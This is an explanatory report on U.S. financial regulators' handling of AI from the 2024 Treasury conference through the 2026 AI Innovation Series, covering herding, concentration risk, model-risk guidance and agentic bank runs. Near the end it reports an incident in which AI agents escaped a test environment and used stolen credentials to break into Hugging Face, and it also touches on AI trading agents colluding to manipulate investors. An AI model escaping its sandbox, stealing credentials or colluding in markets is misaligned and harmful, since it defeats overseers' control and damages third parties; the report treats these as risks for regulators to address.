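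Hsu doubted that contracts and lawsuits alone could enforce such a division. In theory, customers could negotiate for suppliers to share liability, or sue them when something went wrong. But Hsu said there was little hope that private lawsuits would produce safe and fair results, given the history of networks, platforms and utilities, though he did not go into that history. The lawyers who spoke to National Magazine gave more concrete reasons for doubt. They said that no Canadian court had yet decided whether an AI developer owes a duty of care to a consumer with whom it has no contract, and that a developer could blame the buyer for training the system badly. Hsu mentioned alternatives, including an industry body that regulates its own members and the British practice of splitting the cost of reimbursing some fraud victims, but did not choose between them.

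Shared responsibility could itself encourage each party to blame the other. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, had recently taken a stricter line on trading algorithms. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* quotes him saying "the buck stops with the manager", who is responsible if choosing a complex algorithm over a simpler one causes trouble. Hall's rule is clear, but it is harder to defend when only the supplier can inspect or change the model. By April 2025, British authorities and firms were working on a shared responsibility model for AI to settle, for example, whether the supplier or the client manages the data.

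The trade press led with different parts of Hsu's speech. Banking Dive led with shared responsibility, ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024) led with controls at each phase, and Nicodemus, writing for Compliance Week, led with the "eventual reckoning". Neither Banking Dive nor ABA Banking Journal mentioned the bank-run scenario.

### Allen and Cohen on markets

Hilary Allen, the law professor, told the conference that AI is "basically applied statistics". A model trained on past data has few or no examples of rare events to learn from. Broadband Breakfast quotes her as saying that people typically ignored rare events before 2008 and that AI would ignore them even more, though it reports no evidence for the comparison. She also warned that attackers could corrupt the data an algorithm relies on, and that firms using the same data and the same few algorithms would all act the same way at the same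 time. Her points are connected, because firms whose models missed the same rare event would all be unprepared for it.

Samara Cohen answered from her experience at the asset manager BlackRock. When a stock index changes its membership, funds that track it must buy the shares that join and sell those that leave. BlackRock uses machine learning to predict trading volumes on those days and how the affected shares' prices will move, and plans its trades accordingly. Cohen said that algorithmic trading and AI were also helping people to take part in bond markets, and that such benefits together help the whole system.

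Allen and Cohen were closer than Broadband Breakfast's headline, "Experts Disagree on Financial AI Use", suggests, as they were largely talking about different conditions. Index changes happen regularly, so a model has plenty of examples to learn from, while Allen was worried about events with very few. Cohen's success with index trades therefore does not address her concern, and her argument does not show that models make ordinary trading worse. Cohen also said the benefits depended on good risk management, and named deepfakes and the misuse of data as threats to confidence.

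Later experiments give each of them some support. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) found that AI traders varied less in strategy than human traders, as Allen would expect, but did not reliably produce large price bubbles. In the simulations in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices stayed closer to fair value as AI traders took a larger share of the market, even when all of them used the same model. But the traders in both experiments could tell what the asset was worth, while Allen worries about traders who all misjudge it. The question was still open in November 2026, when the Bank of England examined what might happen if many AI agents responded to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

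### Testing, guidance or bans

Lisa Rice of the National Fair Housing Alliance wanted substantial testing of AI before its release. She proposed that a team of trusted institutions test each model for bias and other harm, partly by staging attacks on it, and see whether they could make it fairer from the outset. Terah Lyons of JPMorgan Chase asked regulators for clearer guidance on responsible use. Allen thought the stakes in some areas were too high to risk a hallucination, and that the rule there should be "just say no".

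Rice's proposal works if testers can find a model's faults before they affect the public. Allen's point about rare events is a reason to doubt that they can, since testers may not think of the situation in which a model fails. A ban avoids that problem but also prevents safe uses. Lyons's request for clear guidance is compatible with either approach, because guidance can be strict or lenient. Hsu's gates are a milder form of testing, which the bank itself would carry out before each new use.

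The Brookings Institution's summary does not specify which uses Allen would ban, who would appoint Rice's testers, or which guidance Lyons found unclear. According to the summary, some participants also wanted federal rules to replace state ones and closer alignment with international standards. Anuj Mallick of EY said that firms were starting to involve their legal, compliance and risk staff in decisions about AI.

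### Shared suppliers, bias and inclusion

Two speakers raised different concerns about concentration risk. Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings worried that firms buying from the same cloud and data companies might collude or fix prices without anyone noticing. Keith Toney of Discover, a card company and bank, said his risk would be greater if he relied on a single cloud platform, because an attacker might compromise the provider. Using several platforms would protect Discover more than it would protect a banking system that depends on the same few platforms.

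Turner Lee's quoted remark does not explain how collusion would happen. Researchers and officials have since described two ways AI traders could coordinate without a shared supplier. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents research on how AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who follow price trends. In *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Jakubowski (2026) reported that Hall had warned of collusion between autonomous trading agents.

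The Brookings summary describes broad agreement that AI could either worsen discrimination or widen access to finance. Rice said AI systems can detect race and gender faster than a person can and were shutting people out of financial and housing markets. Scott White, Virginia's insurance commissioner, raised the possibility of "micro-pricing" and warned that models processing huge datasets could amplify bias. Turner Lee, however, suggested that human decision-makers might be defeating efforts to reduce discrimination.

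Jo Ann Barefoot of the Alliance for Innovative Regulation hoped that an AI agent could help consumers who are too busy or inexperienced to manage their money well. Jon Fortt, the moderator, doubted that people would be as interested in a slightly better savings rate as in betting or buying Bitcoin. Neither is recorded as connecting this with financial stability, but the two are linked because banks rely partly on depositors who seldom move their money. An agent that watches for better rates all day could also withdraw the money as soon as it found bad news, which is the run that Foster later described.

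### Regulators' own skills and tools

Erie Meyer of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that regulators needed "the right talent in the room" to understand how firms work and where the risks are. Fabio Natalucci of the International Monetary Fund proposed that regulators first follow developments, then ask whether AI merely speeds up familiar dangers or creates new ones, and then decide whether their rules and risk models need to change. Distinguishing familiar dangers from new ones is useful because they may need different remedies. Regulators may be able to adapt existing defences to a faster bank run, but an AI agent that starts runs for profit may call for new ones.

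Barefoot wanted regulators to use AI themselves, for instance to analyse more data when they examine banks for discriminatory lending. Todd Conklin, the Treasury's chief AI officer, said such work can be slow. The Treasury had begun moving its national security systems to the cloud about ten years earlier, partly to prepare for AI, and was only then seeing results.

Aaron Klein of Brookings recalled that in 2007 regulators had called banks safer than ever because none were failing, and asked whether AI would have led them to respond differently. The summary does not include an answer. Allen's account of AI suggests that a model trained on years with few bank failures might have reached the same conclusion as the regulators. AI would have helped only if someone had given it other evidence, such as falling lending standards, and asked it to look for weaknesses that had not yet caused a failure.

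## What came of the conference?

Yellen made two firm commitments at the conference: the Treasury would request public comments on AI in finance and hold a roundtable on AI in insurance. It had done both by the end of September 2024. Larger changes came in 2026 under a new Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who regarded slow adoption of AI as a risk in itself. The Treasury tied its new programme to President Trump's AI policy, not to the conference.

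### The request for information

On 6 June 2024, the Treasury released its request for information (RFI), a formal call for public comment that creates no new rules. Hashmall and colleagues noted that the conference was then under way. Officials must have written the RFI beforehand, so the conference publicized it but did not shape it. Five agencies had made a similar request in 2021, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission had asked about AI in derivatives markets in January 2024.

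The U.S. Treasury's *Request for Information on Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contained 19 questions, most of them in several parts, about how firms use AI, its benefits and risks, and what the government should do next. Its list of possible risks included "monoculture" and herding, the word that Yellen avoided. Officials referred readers to a speech by Gensler for more on such risks.

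But none of the Treasury's 19 questions was about herding. The closest was question 6, about where firms' AI models came from and how far they connected with other firms' models. The Treasury could have found shared suppliers by comparing replies, but only if many firms had named their suppliers in letters that it planned to publish.

### What the replies showed

The comment period closed on 12 August. The Treasury received 103 letters from financial firms, technology suppliers, consumer groups and others, and published its findings on 19 December. Jensen and Laxton (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, reported that firms used older kinds of AI in virtually every part of their business, while many uses of generative AI were at an early stage. They also quoted a figure that 78% of financial firms used generative AI in at least one way, which comes from an IBM survey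 of 600 bank executives. Only 8% of those surveyed described a more systematic approach across the whole business.

Some banks were wary of letting language models talk to customers, because wrong answers could make them liable and damage their reputations. Jensen and Laxton thought this fear was reasonable and cited the Air Canada case. Some respondents wanted regulators to approve customer-facing models in advance, while others preferred to tell customers when AI had informed a decision. Several ideas had drawbacks. For example, an official certificate for AI products might help a small bank choose a supplier, but one respondent warned that a licensing requirement could leave even fewer suppliers in the market.

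Jensen and Laxton explained in a footnote that financial stability was not their focus, because FSOC and others had covered it elsewhere. This is a strange gap in the main product of an RFI that the Treasury launched at a conference on financial stability. Even so, some of the replies they summarised were more specific than Yellen's speech. Respondents warned that an interruption at one AI provider could cause disruption across the financial system, that AI might drive bank runs, and that shared models and data could make herding harder to predict. Some suggested that regulators require firms to introduce AI in stages. This resembles Hsu's gates, except that banks could not choose whether to have them.

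The Treasury made five recommendations:

- Governments, regulators and firms should keep working together on consistent standards for AI.
- Officials should study gaps in existing rules, including the different supervision of banks and nonbanks, and the risk of harm to consumers.
- Regulators should coordinate improvements to risk management frameworks and clarify what they expect of firms.
- Industry and government should share more information about AI and consider monitoring concentration among its providers.
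- Firms should check that each use of AI complies with the law before they deploy it, and check again periodically.

The last was the most direct, and it largely restated a duty that firms already had. In *Treasury's Post-2024 RFI Report on AI in Financial Services* (2025), the law firm Debevoise nevertheless expected new guidance, standards and laws to arrive within about a year and determine which uses of generative AI were permissible. The forecast proved wrong in one important respect, because bank regulators left generative AI out of their guidance on models when they revised it in 2026.

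FSOC published its annual report on 6 December 2024. According to Jensen and Laxton, the Council recommended continued monitoring of AI so that policy could address emerging risks while still allowing gains in efficiency. This central advice was much the same as in 2023, before the conference. The Council also asked Congress to ensure that regulators could examine the outside suppliers financial firms rely on, since some regulators have more authority over suppliers than others. This matters for concentration risk because an examiner with access to a large AI supplier could see how many banks depend on it.

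### The insurance roundtable and scenario analysis

NOLHGA (2024), an association of the state bodies that protect customers of failed life and health insurers, reported Yellen's promise that the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office would hold a roundtable. It was to cover the benefits and challenges of AI, best practices, and ways to protect consumers from discrimination. The office held it on 24 September 2024. *U.S. Department of the Treasury Hosts Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. Treasury, 2024) reports that insurers, consumer groups, state regulators and academics attended and discussed all the promised subjects. This is the clearest example of a promise made at the conference and kept. But the Treasury's short account mentions no decisions, and the risks it lists, such as unfairness and loss of privacy, concern customers more than the stability of the financial system.

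Yellen had only suggested scenario analysis, so no one was obliged to carry it out. In 2026 the Treasury used a related method, a tabletop exercise in which officials from several agencies talked through an imagined crisis, but the subject was geopolitical risk rather than AI. The Bank of England's experiments with simulated AI agents come closer to what Yellen described.

Representative Foster's "agentic AI bank run" would be an obvious subject for a tabletop exercise. Banking Dive reports that in June 2026 Foster told regulators that Silicon Valley Bank could have failed in seconds instead of hours if depositors had used AI agents, and asked them to come up with a plan. An exercise could examine what determines whether a bank could realistically fail that fast, such as how quickly payment systems move large sums and whether the bank can slow withdrawals.

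### The AI Innovation Series

Bessent announced the AI Innovation Series at FSOC's meeting on 11 December 2025. FSOC's staff ran it with the Treasury's AI Transformation Office. The Council also has an AI Working Group, whose job is to explore how AI could promote financial stability and to monitor the risks.

The series consisted of four roundtables, which the Treasury held in 2026. They covered strategy and governance (4 March), value and efficiency (7 April), cybersecurity and risk management (27 April), and financial stability and economic security (19 May). The table compares the series with the 2024 conference.

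| | 2024 conference | 2026 series |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Discuss systemic risks, the balance between innovation and caution, and effective oversight | Find the most valuable uses of AI and practical ways to expand them while preserving safety and soundness |
| Participants | Regulators, financial firms, a cloud company, academics, consumer and civil rights advocates | Regulators and senior leaders of banks, asset managers, insurers, market utilities and technology firms |
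| Public record | Video, published speeches and a summary with named speakers | Short official readouts that name the keynote speaker and call everyone else "participants" |

The purpose in the table comes from the U.S. Treasury's web page about the programme, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series*. The Treasury's readouts, published as *AI Innovation Series* (2026), do not list consumer groups or academics among those present. However, senior regulators who are not among the known speakers of 2024 spoke at the series. Paul Atkins, the chair of the SEC, spoke at the first roundtable, and Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, spoke at the third.

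The public also had less chance to follow the series. ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC, Treasury Department launch effort to support financial sector AI adoption* (2026) reported the launch on 23 March, almost three weeks after the first roundtable, and noted that the announcement gave no dates. Anonymity may let a bank speak more freely about a weakness, but it also prevents readers from finding out which firms asked for looser rules, or how many others agreed.

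Firms repeated many requests from the 2024 letters, asking again for clearer expectations, more consistent rules and help with suppliers. According to the U.S. Treasury, several firms at the third roundtable said that vendors may add AI to their products without telling the financial firms that use them. A bank cannot assess a model if it does not know the model is there. Participants also wanted regulators to clarify their expectations about suppliers' suppliers, which banks largely cannot control.

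The final roundtable had financial stability in its title, but the U.S. Treasury's readout focuses on growth, jobs and geopolitics and doesn't mention herding, opaque models or bank runs. Participants did discuss bottlenecks in energy and hardware, a form of country-level concentration risk.

They also asked that rules for AI be no stricter than rules for humans doing the same work. That standard is sensible for a single task at a single firm, but it doesn't account for shared models, whose errors add up across firms in a way that the errors of separate loan officers do not.

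### Can reluctance to innovate threaten stability?

In the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Launches the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Innovation Series*, Bessent described a move away from regulation "focused on constraint" and towards treating the failure to adopt useful technology as a risk. Christina Skinner, a successor to Sandra Lee as the Treasury's deputy assistant secretary for FSOC, developed this argument when the series ended. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series*, she said that rules made for another era can make firms reluctant to innovate, and that this reluctance "can become a source of financial stability risk".

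Her argument is persuasive for defensive tools. Criminals do not wait for a regulator's approval to use AI, and Hsu had already described how they clone voices and fake video calls. If banks cannot use AI to detect such attacks, their defences will fall behind. A successful attack on a payment system with no ready substitute could then stop transactions at many firms, which is one of the ways damage can spread under the Council's own framework. Participants at the first roundtable made the same point about cyberattacks, fraud and financial crime.

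The case is much weaker for lending and trading. A bank that is slow to adopt a better credit model may lose customers to its rivals, but that is ordinary competition. Inefficiency rarely meets the definition of a threat in the Council's framework. Wider adoption may also increase the risks discussed in 2024, because more firms will depend on the same models and suppliers, and Hsu had warned against a race to adopt AI.

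Skinner also blamed regulation for the reluctance, but the letters of 2024 suggest that some of it had other causes. Banks worried that models would give customers false answers, a problem that changing a supervisor's guidance would not fix. The published statements include no estimate of how much useful AI the rules have held back. Most support for the argument comes from firms that would benefit from lighter supervision. They may be right, but their interest is a reason to ask for figures.

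### The new guidance on model risk

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the earlier version of the guidance on model risk management in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. Yellen had cited it at the conference to show that regulators were not starting from scratch.

Her own department, the U.S. Treasury, was less confident. It wrote in the RFI, released the same day, that the principles were neutral about technology but "may not be applicable to certain AI models and tools". Some firms had already told the Treasury that their existing frameworks might not be adequate for the newest AI. The guidance also applied only to banks, so it did not cover hedge funds or online lenders without a bank charter.

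The regulators had revised the guidance by April 2026. Bowman cited the revision at the third roundtable as part of the Federal Reserve's effort to keep its rules suited to fast-changing technology. According to the U.S. Treasury, Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, told the final roundtable on 19 May that the guidance's expectations are not intended to apply to generative and agentic AI.

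Gould argued that supervision should evolve alongside AI so that banks can grow and keep the public's confidence. The Treasury's account of the speech gives no specific reason for the exclusion. One plausible reason is that traditional tests rely on repeatable results, which generative models may not give. An examiner who insisted on these tests might block a harmless tool that summarises documents, or approve a dangerous one because it passed irrelevant tests.

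But firms at the first roundtable had asked for modern expectations, especially on how to validate generative AI and when an AI agent needs a human in the loop. An exclusion only partly meets that request, because banks learn which guidance to disregard but not how to test a chatbot or limit an agent. It also treats models differently according to the technology inside them, which is an odd response to an industry that kept asking for technology-neutral rules.

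Banks' use of generative AI is still subject to some supervision. Consumer protection laws apply whatever technology a lender uses, and guidance from 2023 holds banks responsible for work they outsource. Bowman also pointed to work by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, on sound practices for adopting AI. Still, the change makes Yellen's remark much less reassuring. The revised guidance can still help with a conventional credit model, but it no longer covers the kinds of AI that most worried people at the conference. A bank at the last of Hsu's gates, about to let an AI agent act by itself, would have to find a standard elsewhere.

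### The attorneys general and Congress

On 24 September 2026, the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) announced that a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general, most of them from states, had asked Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately. They said the financial system was among the things at risk. Their main example was an attack in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

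Although none of the incidents in the announcement involved a bank, they make one part of Hsu's bank-run scenario more credible, namely that an agent may seriously harm others while pursuing the goal it was given. The attorneys general blamed such behavior on training that rewards models for achieving goals and so encourages reckless methods.

The attorneys general objected to the lack of regulation in general, and the announcement does not mention the guidance on model risk. Pape (2026) connected the two in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, an American Banker article, noting that bank regulators had spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance while the attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction.

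The two sides also disagree about what the public should learn about AI incidents. Firms at the roundtables wanted to report incidents confidentially and without punishment. The attorneys general wanted the government to lead the response and publish its findings. A firm that expects publicity may report less, but if reports stay secret, other firms using the same model may never learn of the model's faults. The attorneys general also insisted that federal law leave state laws in place, whereas many firms that wrote to the Treasury in 2024 wanted consistent federal standards to reduce conflicts between states.

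### The Council's position

FSOC met in closed session on 15 July 2026. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026), Treasury staff briefed members on the AI Working Group and the four roundtables. In a separate presentation on financial stability, staff discussed cybersecurity and how AI might affect jobs and capital markets.

The Treasury had said the roundtables would inform policy recommendations on removing barriers to innovation. Its account of the July meeting doesn't mention any such recommendations or any decision about AI. Members heard about plans for the 2026 annual report, and the only recorded vote was to approve the minutes of their May meeting.
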